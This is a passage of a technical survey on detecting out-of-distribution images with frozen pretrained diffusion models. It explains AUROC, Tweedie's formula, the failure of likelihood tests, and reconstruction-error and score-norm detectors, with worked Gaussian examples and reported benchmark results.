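# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with a pretrained diffusion model, without further training

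## What the test must decide and what a diffusion model provides

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that come from a different source than the data a system was designed for. The data that count as normal are called in-distribution (ID) data. A classifier of chest X-rays returns a diagnosis even for a photograph of a dog, often with high confidence, and a detector in front of it can hold such an input back. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from data. It is mostly used to generate images, starting from pure noise and removing a little of it at each step. The network can only do this well if it has learned what clean images look like, so a frozen diffusion model, one whose weights are not changed, may also help to judge whether a new input resembles the ID data.

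### The task and how researchers grade it

The person building the detector has unlabelled ID samples but no examples of foreign inputs, because nobody knows beforehand what will turn up. From the ID samples alone, they must construct a function that gives each new input a single score for how foreign it is. Whether a higher score means more foreign or more normal is a matter of convention, which is worth checking before comparing two papers. The score rises for normal inputs in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) and for foreign ones in *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues, 2025).

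The usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a random OOD input gets a more suspicious value than a random ID input, so a detector that assigns values at random has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose a detector gives three ID inputs the values 1, 2 and 4, and two OOD inputs the values 3 and 5, where higher means more suspicious. Of the six possible pairs of an ID input and an OOD input, five are in the right order and one is not (3 against 4), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

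An AUROC of 0.1, unlike 0.5, means that the detector separates the two sources well but ranks them in the wrong order. Reversing the sign of its score would give 0.9, but someone building the detector with only ID samples cannot tell that the sign needs reversing.

Most of the published results come from a handful of image collections:

- CIFAR-10: small colour photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle, among them frogs, horses, ships and trucks.
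- CIFAR-100: photographs of the same size and style, with a hundred classes.
- SVHN: house numbers from street photographs.
- CelebA: faces of celebrities.
- Textures: photographs of surfaces and patterns.

An image from CIFAR or SVHN has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. "CIFAR-10 vs SVHN" means that CIFAR-10 is the ID data and SVHN is the OOD data. The reverse pair is a separate task, often much easier or harder. Heng and colleagues use twelve pairs, with CIFAR-10, SVHN and CelebA as ID data, each against four other datasets. Shoushtari and colleagues use a different twelve, with CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA as ID data, each against the other three. The two groups' averages over twelve pairs are therefore not comparable.

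### Denoiser, noise prediction and score

Training begins with a clean image x. The training program draws a noise level σ and a vector z of standard Gaussian noise, and forms the noised image

y = x + σz.

The network takes y and the noise level σ as inputs and returns an estimate D(y) of the clean image x. Because σ is an input, one network can handle all noise levels, as *A Survey on Diffusion Models for Inverse Problems* (2024) explains. The loss is the squared distance ‖D(y) − x‖², averaged over images, noise levels and noise draws. Many networks instead predict the noise z, with the loss ‖ε(y) − z‖².

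Many clean images could have led to the same y. Under a squared loss, the best guess is their average, E[x | y], weighted by how plausible each one is given y. This average is nearly the original image when there is little noise, and becomes a blur close to the mean of the training set when there is a lot.

A short calculation links this average to the score, which is the gradient of the log density of the noised data. The version here follows the proof in *Inverse problems with diffusion models* (2025). The density of y is an integral over all clean images: p(y) = ∫ p(x) N(y; x, σ²I) dx. Differentiating the Gaussian inside the integral with respect to y brings down a factor (x − y)/σ². Dividing by p(y) then turns the weights in the integral into the plausibilities of the clean images given y, and the result is

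∇ log p(y) = (E[x | y] − y) / σ².

Rearranged, this is Tweedie's formula: the ideal denoiser is D(y) = y + σ² ∇ log p(y). In words, the best clean guess is the noised image moved a step of size σ² towards higher density. Because y − D(y) is whatever the denoiser removes, the noise prediction follows at once:

ε(y) = (y − D(y)) / σ = −σ ∇ log p(y).

Any one of the denoiser, the noise prediction and the score is enough to compute the other two. In practice, conversion errors come mostly from differences in notation. Denoising diffusion probabilistic models (DDPM), a 2020 design that many detectors build on, shrink the image while adding noise, so the noised input is √ᾱ x + √(1−ᾱ) z, where ᾱ falls from one towards zero. Dividing by √ᾱ restores the additive form with σ = √((1−ᾱ)/ᾱ), and *GEPC* (2026) uses this to derive its version of Tweedie's formula. Heng and colleagues call the noise prediction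 "the score", and Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, define the score with the opposite sign.

The formulas are exact for the ideal denoiser of the base dataset, the data used to train the diffusion model. A real network only approximates that denoiser, and because it was not trained on noised images from elsewhere, its output for an OOD input is an extrapolation.

A Gaussian example makes all of this computable by hand. Let the ID data follow N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions, so that every pixel value is an independent draw with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Let the OOD data follow N(0, 0.04 I): the mean is the same, but the standard deviation is 0.2. If 0 stands for mid-grey, the OOD images are faded, low-contrast ones. Now add noise with σ = 1. The noised ID data follow N(0, 2I), their score is −y/2, and Tweedie's formula gives

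D(y) = y − y/2 = y/2.

Because the image and noise have equal variance, the ideal denoiser's image estimate and noise prediction are both y/2, half the noised input y. The denoiser also halves the input when the image is a faded OOD one, although a denoiser built for faded images would keep only 0.04/1.04 of the input, or about 4 per cent.

### What "training-free" covers

A detector is training-free if building it requires no weight updates, regardless of who trained the diffusion model it uses or on what data. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) describes its detector as training-free, but lists among its limitations that it needs a diffusion model trained on the ID data. The label is fair if such a model already exists. A hospital with a few hundred scans of an unusual kind would first have to train one, and the paper names scarce ID data and the expense of training as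 obstacles. The model would also need retraining whenever the ID data changed.

Heng and colleagues use one model, trained on CelebA or ImageNet, for every task. They then run the ID samples through the frozen network, compute a statistic for each, and fit a density estimate to the values. A new input is suspicious if the estimated density at its value is low. Barkley and colleagues do the same with a different statistic. Training still matters, although someone else has already done it. With random weights in the network, the average AUROC of Heng and colleagues' method over their twelve pairs was 0.501, compared with 0.931 for the CelebA model.

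The meaning of a statistic depends on whether the base dataset is the ID data. If it is, a large denoising error is itself some evidence that the input is out-of-distribution. If the base dataset is CelebA and the ID data are house numbers, a large error shows only that the input is hard for a model of faces, and the detector's information about house numbers comes entirely from calibration. Both kinds of detector need ID samples to establish which values are normal.

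### Why the likelihood misleads

The obvious candidate for the number is the likelihood, the density of the input under a model of the ID data. Christopher Bishop proposed this use of density models in 1994. Diffusion models provide it too, because their training loss, summed over noise levels with suitable weights, is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood. An input with a low loss therefore has a high likelihood and ought to be normal.

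Out-of-distribution inputs often do not receive a lower likelihood than in-distribution ones. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, an invertible network with an exactly computable likelihood, on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 bits per dimension and SVHN images only 2.389, where fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. Over the 3,072 dimensions of an image, the gap is about 3,300 bits, or 2,290 nats (the equivalent unit for natural logarithms). Two other kinds of generative model also gave the out-of-distribution images higher likelihoods, and averaging five Glow models did not fix the problem.

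Diffusion models have the same problem. Heng and colleagues trained one on CIFAR-10 and measured an AUROC of 0.091 for its likelihood against SVHN, meaning that a house number gets a lower likelihood than a CIFAR-10 photograph in only about one pair out of eleven. Reversing the sign of the score doesn't solve this. With CelebA as ID data, their likelihood results are 0.105 against SVHN and 0.814 against CIFAR-10, so either sign fails badly on one of these tasks.

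Other groups report different AUROCs for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. Goodier and Campbell (2023), in *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, report 0.941 for the likelihood bound. Yet their plot shows a higher loss for CIFAR-10 than for SVHN across the noise levels, which with the usual sign should put the AUROC below 0.5. A reversed sign would explain the discrepancy, since 1 − 0.941 is 0.059, close to Heng and colleagues' figure, but this is a guess. Shoushtari and colleagues report 0.545, which is near chance, and reversing the sign would give 0.455, not 0.091. With the usual sign, none of these results supports using the likelihood as a test.

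The Gaussian example has the same fault. The log density of an input x under the ID distribution is a constant minus ‖x‖²/2, and ‖x‖² averages 3,072 for ID inputs and 0.04 × 3,072, or about 123, for OOD inputs. OOD inputs therefore get a log density that is higher by half the difference, about 1,475 nats on average, while the standard deviation among ID inputs is only 39 nats. The AUROC of the likelihood is practically zero even though the model of the ID data is perfect, so better training cannot fix the problem.

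Nalisnick and colleagues found a milder version of this arrangement in real images. SVHN has roughly the same pixel means as CIFAR-10 and a smaller variance, so it "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, as they put it. Its variance is 79 to 89 per cent of CIFAR-10's, depending on the colour channel, compared with 4 per cent in the Gaussian example. They approximated the likelihood gap between two datasets with equal means as ½ Tr[H(Σ_OOD − Σ_ID)], where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density and Σ_OOD and Σ_ID are the datasets' covariances. In the Gaussian example, H is −I and the formula gives the 1,475 nats exactly.

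#### High density, no samples

A model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates anything like a house number, although house numbers have a higher density under it than CIFAR-10 images do. This is possible because probability is density times volume, and in many dimensions the volume of a ball falls very quickly as its radius shrinks. Samples from N(0, I) in 3,072 dimensions nearly all lie about √3,072 ≈ 55.4 from the origin, give or take 0.7, while the OOD inputs lie at about 11.1. The log-density is 1,475 nats higher at 11.1, but a ball of that radius has 5^−3,072 times the volume of a ball of radius 55.4, a reduction of 4,944 nats. The difference is about 3,470 nats, so the probability that an ID sample lands that close to the origin is around e^−3,470.

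The thin shell at radius 55.4 is this distribution's typical set, the set of inputs whose negative log density is close to its average, the entropy. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed testing whether an input belongs to this set, so that a likelihood that is too high is as suspicious as one that is too low. For N(0, I), the negative log density differs from the entropy by ½ |3,072 − ‖x‖²|. This difference is about 31 nats for an average ID input and 1,475 for an average OOD input, so the two-sided test succeeds completely in this example, unlike the one-sided test, which failed completely.

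The typicality test misses OOD data whose typical set lies inside the model's, as its inventors point out. In the Gaussian example, an image in which every pixel equals 1 has ‖x‖² = 3,072 and gets a perfect result, though no ID sample looks like it. For a typicality test on Glow with real images, Heng and colleagues list results of 0.870 for CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.548 for CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, extend the argument to data that fill only a few of the available dimensions, as images do. Their example is a mixture of two flattened Gaussian clouds in three dimensions, where the ID cloud extends in two directions and the OOD cloud in just one. If the standard deviation is 1 in the wide directions and 0.001 in the flat ones, and only 1 per cent of samples come from the OOD cloud, the density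 at its centre is still about ten times that at the centre of the ID cloud. This also explains why the fault arises when the OOD data are simpler than the ID data, but not the reverse. Kamkari and colleagues confirmed it for a diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST, a set of greyscale pictures of clothing. The model assigns higher likelihoods to the handwritten digits of MNIST.

#### Input complexity

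An image's simplicity can be measured by how small a file compressor makes it. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, took images of random noise and averaged them over larger and larger blocks, until each was a single flat colour. The likelihood under a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 rose as the images became plainer. Across their datasets, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9 for models trained on CIFAR-10, so ranking the inputs by compressed size, which requires no training on CIFAR-10, would have given almost the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

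Diffusion models tend to assign high likelihood to simple images, whatever dataset they come from, and this effect is strongest at low noise levels. Goodier and Campbell explain that faint noise is easier to distinguish from a plain background than from a busy one. The network therefore predicts the noise in a simple image easily, and the small loss counts as a high likelihood.

Serrà and colleagues corrected for this by subtracting the compressed size from the negative log-likelihood, both in bits per dimension. This raised Glow's AUROC on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The correction also restores the right order in the Gaussian example. With a compressor that codes each source at its ideal length, the corrected value averages 0 for ID inputs and 3,470 nats for OOD inputs.

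With diffusion models the correction has proved much less dependable. Heng and colleagues applied it to the likelihoods of their own models, with these AUROCs:

| ID vs OOD | Likelihood | Likelihood, corrected for complexity |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.091 | 0.921 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.105 | 0.972 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.080 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.814 | 0.485 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.519 |

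The correction restores detection on the two pairs with simple OOD images but fails on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, which the plain likelihood separated almost perfectly. This may be because a general-purpose compressor uses so many bits on busy photographs that the correction subtracts too much. The restored detection is also in some doubt, since Shoushtari and colleagues got only 0.540 with the same correction on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 stays at chance with or without the correction, which can't help because the two datasets are about equally complex.

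## Reconstructing the input and measuring the error

A detector can avoid using densities by damaging the input, repairing it with the diffusion model, and measuring how far the repaired copy is from the original. This distance is called the reconstruction error. A model trained on faces should repair a damaged face well, but turn a damaged house number into something more like a face. For all the detectors in this section, the base dataset is the ID data or something very close to it, so a large error counts as evidence that the input is out-of-distribution.

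### Noise as an adjustable bottleneck

Before diffusion models existed, researchers measured reconstruction error with autoencoders. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. If the code is too short, the network cannot rebuild even ID inputs, and if it is too long, the network copies everything, including OOD inputs. The designer has to fix the size of this bottleneck before training, and the right size varies between datasets. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) reports that changing the depth and memory size of one autoencoder raised its AUROC from 0.569 to 0.915 on FashionMNIST vs MNIST but lowered it from 0.986 to 0.893 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10.

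With a diffusion model, the noise acts as the bottleneck, and the user can adjust it after training. In the earlier Gaussian example, where ID data come from N(0, I), the ideal denoiser multiplies the noised input by 1/(1 + σ²). This factor is about 0.99 at σ = 0.1, 0.5 at σ = 1 and about 0.01 at σ = 10, where the output is almost the same whatever the input was.

A single call of the denoiser gives only a blur when there is a lot of noise, so most of the detectors below remove the noise in many small steps to get a sharp image. If they start from pure noise, that image is a new sample unrelated to the input. With a model trained on SVHN, Graham and colleagues found that restored house numbers still resembled the originals after noising to timestep 500 or 600 out of 1,000. Images from other datasets started to look different after timestep 100, and by 400 almost nothing of them was left.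 The useful noise levels for this model are therefore somewhere between timesteps 100 and 600.

The simplest design uses one noise level. In *AnoDDPM*, Wyatt, Leach and colleagues train a diffusion model on MRI slices of healthy brains and use it to find tumours. They add noise up to timestep 250 of 1,000, restore the slice, and mark every pixel whose squared error exceeds 0.5. Since the model has only learned healthy tissue, a tumour should vanish from the restored slice and show up in the difference between the restored slice and the original.

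With Gaussian noise this hardly worked, with a pixel-level AUROC of 0.60. Gaussian noise is equally strong at every spatial frequency, whereas images have most of their energy in coarse structure. The noise therefore hides fine detail first and leaves a large tumour visible, so the model reconstructs the tumour along with the rest of the image. Simplex noise, a smooth random pattern, disturbs coarse structure more and raised the AUROC to 0.86. However, the model must also train on simplex noise, which rules out using a frozen model trained on Gaussian noise.

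Wyatt and colleagues chose timestep 250 by a grid search on scans with tumours, which someone with only ID samples cannot do. The best timestep differed widely between two patients who both had large tumours. For fetal brain scans, *Diffusion Models for Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Fetal Brain Ultrasound* (2024) reports the best results at timestep 50, with an AUROC of 0.708.

### A hundred noise levels and two distances

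Graham and colleagues avoid the choice by using the whole range of noise levels. Their detector, which later papers call DDPM-OOD, uses a diffusion model trained on the ID data and processes an input in five steps:

1. Make 100 noised copies of the input, at timesteps 10, 20, 30 and so on up to 1,000.
2. Restore each copy to a clean image. A fast sampler keeps this to about 5,000 network evaluations.
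3. Compare each restored image with the input in two ways, by the mean squared error over pixels and by a perceptual distance called LPIPS. This gives 200 numbers.
4. Turn each number into a Z-score: subtract the mean that ID validation images have at the same noise level and distance, and divide by their standard deviation.
5. Average the 200 Z-scores. A high average means that the input is suspicious.

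LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) is meant to measure how different two images look to a person. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018) introduced it, and *AEROBLADE* (2024), a paper on recognising generated images, describes the calculation. Both images go through a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. At several layers, LPIPS multiplies each channel of the activations by a weight fitted to human judgements of similarity, then takes the distance between the two images' activations at each position. It averages these distances over the positions and adds up the averages from the layers.

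A detector that uses LPIPS is still training-free, but it contains a second network, pretrained on labelled photographs. Some of the detector's performance may therefore come from that network rather than from the diffusion model.

Graham and colleagues tested DDPM-OOD on 15 pairs. Seven paired two different datasets, and eight paired a dataset with its own images flipped vertically or horizontally. The AUROC was at least 0.974 on six of the seven pairs of different datasets and 0.685 on the other, CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. DDPM-OOD outperformed the strongest competing method, a density estimate over several statistics of a Glow model, on 13 of the 15 pairs.

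The detector scored about chance on left-to-right flips of CIFAR-10 (0.505) and CelebA (0.503). This is hardly a fault, because a mirrored photograph of a horse is still a normal photograph. Top-to-bottom flips should be easier to detect, but the detector did well only on faces (0.933), and much less well on CIFAR-10 (0.632) and house numbers (0.582).

The medical test used MedNIST, which has six classes of scan: hand X-rays, chest X-rays, chest CT, abdomen CT, head CT and breast MRI. Graham and colleagues trained one model per class, treated the other five classes as OOD, and ran the test at two image sizes. The lowest of the twelve AUROCs was 0.993. The task is easy because classes such as hand X-rays and head CT look very different, and a plain autoencoder already reached AUROCs between 0.895 and 0.997. The result still shows that the method works on larger images without new settings.

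The range of noise levels explains less of this success than the choice of distance does. Graham and colleagues also ran a version of AnoDDPM with Gaussian noise, timestep 250 only, and squared error. Its AUROCs average 0.668 over the 15 pairs. Using all 100 noise levels with squared error alone brings the average to 0.717, and adding LPIPS brings it to 0.795. The AUROCs for the pairs of different colour datasets show where the gain comes from:

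| ID vs OOD | Squared error only | LPIPS only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 vs SVHN | 0.402 | 0.985 | 0.979 |
| CIFAR-10 vs CelebA | 0.703 | 0.505 | 0.685 |
| CelebA vs SVHN | 0.775 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| CelebA vs CIFAR-10 | 0.863 | 0.983 | 0.990 |
| SVHN vs CIFAR-10 | 0.973 | 0.923 | 0.990 |
| SVHN vs CelebA | 0.997 | 0.875 | 0.996 |

On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, squared error alone is worse than chance, so the model trained on CIFAR-10 tends to restore the pixel values of house numbers more accurately than those of CIFAR-10 photographs. LPIPS alone is at chance on CIFAR-10 vs CelebA. Someone with only ID samples cannot tell in advance which metric will fail, and using both reduces detection performance very little on the pairs where one would have been enough.

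Averaging the Z-scores can miss OOD inputs with unusually small errors, because small errors lower the average and make the input look normal. Graham and colleagues tried two replacements that model the joint distribution of the 200 values and can also flag errors that are too small. Neither beat the plain average on any pair, probably because both overfitted the noise in the ID values.

### Masking part of the image

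Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Diffusion Inpainting*, damage the image by blanking out half of it rather than by adding noise, then let the diffusion model fill in the gaps. Their detector, Lift, Map, Detect (LMD), divides the image into an 8 × 8 grid and blanks alternate squares in a checkerboard pattern. In a CIFAR image, each square is 4 × 4 pixels.

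To fill the blank squares, the model starts from pure noise and denoises step by step. After each step, the detector overwrites the visible squares with the original pixels, noised to the current level, so that the new content has to fit its surroundings. The detector repeats this ten times, swapping the blank and visible squares each time, and takes the median LPIPS distance between the reconstructions and the original.

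The size of the gaps is now the bottleneck. On MNIST vs KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, the 8 × 8 checkerboard reached 0.984. One large hole in the middle scored near chance, because too little of an ordinary digit remained to restore it.

Liu and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.907 for LMD over twelve pairs, six of them among small greyscale datasets. The likelihood corrected for input complexity averaged 0.833. LMD reached 0.992 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, though a later rerun gave a much lower figure. On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, it scored 0.607. On larger images, at 256 × 256 pixels, a single attempt gave 0.991 for 100 celebrity faces against 100 ImageNet photographs, using a model trained on a different collection of faces.

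Masking made little difference. When Liu and colleagues replaced it with noise up to timestep 500 and left the rest unchanged, the AUROC fell from 0.992 to 0.976 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and from 0.607 to 0.600 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100. The choice of distance had a large effect. On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, the AUROC was 0.155 with mean squared error and 0.329 with SSIM, an older similarity measure that compares local brightness, contrast and structure.

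On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the best of the four distances used features from SimCLRv2, a network trained without labels, and reached 0.713. But a detector without a diffusion model, which only measured how typical an input's pretrained features are, reached 0.806. For a near-OOD pair like this, good features seem to help more than a good restoration.

### Inputs with a familiar background

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Projection Regret*, argue that reconstruction error does so badly on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 because images of different objects can have similar backgrounds, such as sky, grass or road. When they added moderate noise to a CIFAR-100 image and restored it with a model trained on CIFAR-10, the object became more like a CIFAR-10 object while the background stayed roughly the same. They call the restored image a projection. If the object fills only a small part of the picture,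 most of the distance between the image and its projection comes from small changes in the background, which don't help identify the dataset the image came from.

Their remedy is to estimate the background's share and subtract it. The projection x′ is an image with ID content and nearly the same background as the input x. Projecting x′ once more should therefore change the background about as much as before, but leave the object alone. With P for the projection and d for the LPIPS distance, the value for an input is

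R(x) = d(x, P(x)) − d(x′, P(x′)),

averaged over several noise draws. Suppose that projecting an OOD image changes its background by 0.25 and its object by 0.05, while an ID image with a busier background changes by 0.35. The plain distances are 0.30 and 0.35, in the wrong order. After the subtraction they are 0.05 and 0.

On CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100, the plain distance gave an AUROC of 0.667 and the subtraction raised it to 0.760, both at the noise levels that work best for this pair. Summing the result over several noise levels gave 0.775. Choi and colleagues chose these levels without OOD images, by finding the ones that best separate ID images from rotated copies. The full method also reached 0.993 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN and 0.995 on SVHN vs CIFAR-10. LMD is weaker on SVHN vs CIFAR-10, and Choi and colleagues suggest that its mask sometimes hides the digit, so the model fills in a different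 one.

The gain depends on which dataset counts as normal. With CIFAR-100 as the normal dataset and CIFAR-10 as out-of-distribution, the AUROC was only 0.577, about the same as LMD's 0.573. A model trained on CIFAR-100's hundred object classes has probably learned enough to restore most CIFAR-10 images.

Choi and colleagues ran these tests with a consistency model, a network that turns a noised image into a sharp clean one in a single evaluation. An ordinary diffusion model gave nearly the same results, so the method does not require a consistency model. It doesn't strictly require LPIPS either. A distance computed from the diffusion network's internal features gave 0.734 on CIFAR-10 vs CIFAR-100 and 0.917 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN. SSIM gave 0.328 on CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, so subtracting the background does not make up for a poor distance measure.

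### A single denoising step

The lower-compute variant skips the step-by-step restoration. It adds noise to the input, calls the denoiser once, and measures the distance between the output and the input, usually averaged over a few noise draws. If the distance is squared error, it is the training loss evaluated on one image. Choi and colleagues found that, at high noise levels, LPIPS works less well on the blurred output than on a full restoration.

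Le Bellier and Audebert (2024), in *Detecting Out-Of-Distribution Earth Observation Images with Diffusion Models*, tested one-step denoising on satellite images. Their models were trained on images taken before floods in Germany and Louisiana, and the images taken afterwards were the OOD data. Squared error gave AUROCs of 0.288 for Germany and 0.422 for Louisiana, both below chance, while LPIPS gave 0.745 and 0.909. But squared error did better than LPIPS, 0.685 to 0.605, when the task was to pick out images with visibly flooded roads or buildings in Germany.

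A trivial baseline is worth running because it can outperform the diffusion method. On an easier test, telling cloudy images from clear ones, one-step denoising with squared error scored 0.851, while the average brightness of the image scored 0.883.

Le Bellier and Audebert also propose a variant without random noise, which follows a deterministic path from the image to a noisy state and back. With LPIPS, it reached 0.879 and 0.945 on the images from before and after the floods. With an exact score and an exact solver, this path would reproduce any image perfectly, whether ID or OOD, so the error reflects only the inaccuracies of the network and the solver. The variant did little or no better than chance at telling German from Louisianan landscapes, with AUROCs between 0.412 and 0.683.

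### Why OOD inputs can be easier to restore

Four groups found that squared error or SSIM ranked OOD inputs as more normal than ID inputs. Better training would not necessarily help, because this can happen even with an ideal denoiser. Javid and colleagues show why by splitting the difference between the average OOD and ID errors into two parts.

Let D_ID be the ideal denoiser for the ID data. Since its output is the average of the clean images that could have produced the noised image y, its expected squared error on ID inputs is the average variance of those clean images, written V_ID. Now imagine a second ideal denoiser, D_OOD, built for the OOD data, with its own average variance V_OOD. The detector doesn't have this second denoiser, but it helps with the algebra. For an OOD input x,

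x − D_ID(y) = [x − D_OOD(y)] + [D_OOD(y) − D_ID(y)].

Square both sides and average. The product of the two brackets averages to zero, because D_OOD(y) is by definition the mean of x given y. What remains is V_OOD plus the average squared distance between the two denoisers' outputs. Subtracting the ID error gives

error on OOD − error on ID = (V_OOD − V_ID) + E‖D_OOD(y) − D_ID(y)‖²,

where the expectation E runs over noised OOD inputs.

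The difference V_OOD − V_ID, or ease term, compares how hard each dataset is to denoise with the denoiser that suits it. It is negative if the OOD data are easier. The squared distance between the denoisers is the extra error from using the wrong one, and is never negative. By Tweedie's formula, it equals σ⁴ times the average squared difference between the two scores, so it can be called the score mismatch. Reconstruction error is a sound test only if the score mismatch exceeds any reduction in error from the OOD data being easier to denoise.

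In the Gaussian example, with ID data from N(0, I), faded OOD images from N(0, 0.04 I) and σ = 1, the OOD data have a large advantage. Per dimension:

- The ID denoiser halves the noised input, and V_ID is 0.50.
- The OOD denoiser keeps 0.04/1.04 of the noised input, and V_OOD is also 0.04/1.04, or about 0.04. The ease term is 0.04 − 0.50 = −0.46.
- The two outputs differ by 0.46 times the noised input, whose variance is 1.04. The mismatch is 0.46² × 1.04 = 0.22.

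The sum is −0.24, with an average error per dimension of 0.50 for ID inputs and 0.26 for OOD inputs. The ID denoiser leaves far too much noise in a faded OOD image, but a typical ID image loses so much real contrast that its error is still larger. Over 3,072 dimensions, the errors add up to 1,536 for ID inputs and about 799 for OOD inputs. The standard deviation of the total error among ID inputs is 39, so practically every OOD input gets a smaller error than every ID input.

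Combining noise levels does not help here, because the faded images have the smaller one-step error at every level. For data with variance v, that error is (σ⁴v + σ²)/(1 + σ²)² per dimension, which increases with v. A full restoration also gives the faded images the smaller error. In this example it multiplies the noised input by 1/√2 instead of 1/2, and the errors become 0.59 for ID and 0.50 for OOD. Subtracting the error of a second projection, as in Projection Regret but with squared error, halves this difference, but the faded images still score lower. A two-sided test would catch them, because their errors are abnormally small.

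Javid and colleagues measured both terms on real images, with CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data. In place of the ideal denoisers they used trained ones, including one trained on SVHN only for this measurement. The SVHN images were easier to denoise, and the mismatch offset only 18 to 51 per cent of that advantage, depending on the pair and the noise level, compared with 48 per cent in the Gaussian example. The sum of the two terms matched the observed difference in error to within 8.3 per cent at all noise levels, and to within 1.3 per cent at the lower ones, so the explanation fits these pairs well.

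It also explains why the reverse pair is much easier. With SVHN as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, the OOD images are harder to denoise, so both terms have the same sign. Squared error alone reached 0.973 on this pair in Graham and colleagues' test. The likelihood, whose bound is built from the same squared errors, showed the same asymmetry.

The formula covers only squared error, and there is no comparable analysis of LPIPS, but Liu and colleagues' examples suggest how the two might differ. When their CIFAR-10 model filled in house numbers, it left so much noise that the digits almost disappeared. On a smooth surface, faint speckle may add little to the squared error but considerably change a classifier's features.

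#### The two-sheet model

The order can reverse even when OOD data are no simpler than ID data. Javid and colleagues construct an example in which the ID data lie on two parallel sheets and the OOD data lie on the plane halfway between them. The data vary in the same way within the sheets and the plane, so only the coordinate across the sheets matters.

Suppose the ID data lies on two sheets at +1 and −1, and the OOD data lies on a plane at 0. If a noised point has coordinate y perpendicular to the sheets, the ideal ID denoiser estimates its clean coordinate as tanh(y/σ²), which is always between the sheets. When there is little noise, it is clear which sheet an ID point came from, so the denoiser returns it to its original position, but it moves OOD points to one of the sheets. At σ = 0.3, the mean squared error in this coordinate is almost zero for ID points and about 0.77 for OOD points,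 so the detector can tell them apart.

With a lot of noise, a point could have come from either sheet, so the denoiser outputs a point near the middle, which is where the OOD points lie. At σ = 3 the average error is about 0.90 for ID points and 0.09 for OOD points, so the OOD points now have the lower error. Real data could behave this way if they form clusters, such as classes of object, and the OOD inputs lie between them.

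A range of noise levels is more useful here than in the Gaussian example, because the low levels give the correct order. Javid and colleagues also prove that the total variance of the plausible clean images, computed with the ID model, is larger on average for OOD inputs at every noise level, even where the reconstruction error is misleading. The denoiser averages the two sheets into one estimate, but the variance still reflects the uncertainty about which sheet is correct. This is partly why they combine reconstruction error with a second measurement in DUO.

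## Measuring noise predictions along the path from image to noise

Detectors based on reconstruction error flag only large errors, so they fail when OOD inputs are easier to restore than ID inputs. Another family of detectors skips reconstruction. These detectors run the network at several noise levels, summarize its noise predictions in a few statistics, and fit a density to the statistics of ID samples. They can therefore flag inputs whose statistics are unusually low as well as those whose statistics are unusually high.

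### Score norms at several noise levels

*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mahmood, Oliva and Styner, 2020) introduced an early example, multiscale score matching analysis (MSMA). It uses a network trained on the ID data to estimate the score at ten noise levels, from σ = 1 down to σ = 0.01, for pixel values between 0 and 1. At each level, MSMA multiplies the length of the score vector by σ, which gives the length of the noise prediction. As the formula is written, the network receives the image without added noise, and only the noise level supplied with it changes. A density model or a nearest-neighbour search then learns which combinations of the ten resulting lengths are normal.

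A one-dimensional toy distribution shows why a single noise level is not enough. Most of the data lie around 10, a few outliers lie around 30, and a small separate bump sits at 50. The score is zero at the top of any bump, so with little noise an outlier at 50 looks as normal as a data point at 10. Adding noise smooths the density, and at σ = 20 the small bump merges into the slope of the large one, which gives the outlier at 50 a large score. At that level, however, the outliers around 30 have scores similar to those of normal points. Similarly, a model trained on FashionMNIST gave handwritten digits about the same score norms as clothing at the lowest noise level, although the ten levels together separated the two much better.

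On CIFAR-10 vs SVHN, Mahmood and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.955 with a Gaussian mixture, 0.967 with a normalising flow and 0.991 with nearest neighbours. All three methods use the same ten numbers, so the differences come only from how the detector learns their normal range. They also used brain scans of children aged 9 to 11 as ID data and scans of younger children as OOD data. The AUROC fell gradually from 0.999 for one-year-olds to 0.950 for six-year-olds, whose brains look more like those of the older group. *Localizing Anomalies via Multiscale Score Matching Analysis* (2024) instead computes the norms for patches of an image to locate the anomaly.

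### A path without randomness

MSMA treats each noise level separately. DiffPath, the detector of Heng and colleagues, follows an image from one level to the next along a deterministic path. The equation for this path comes from comparing two ways of spreading out a density.

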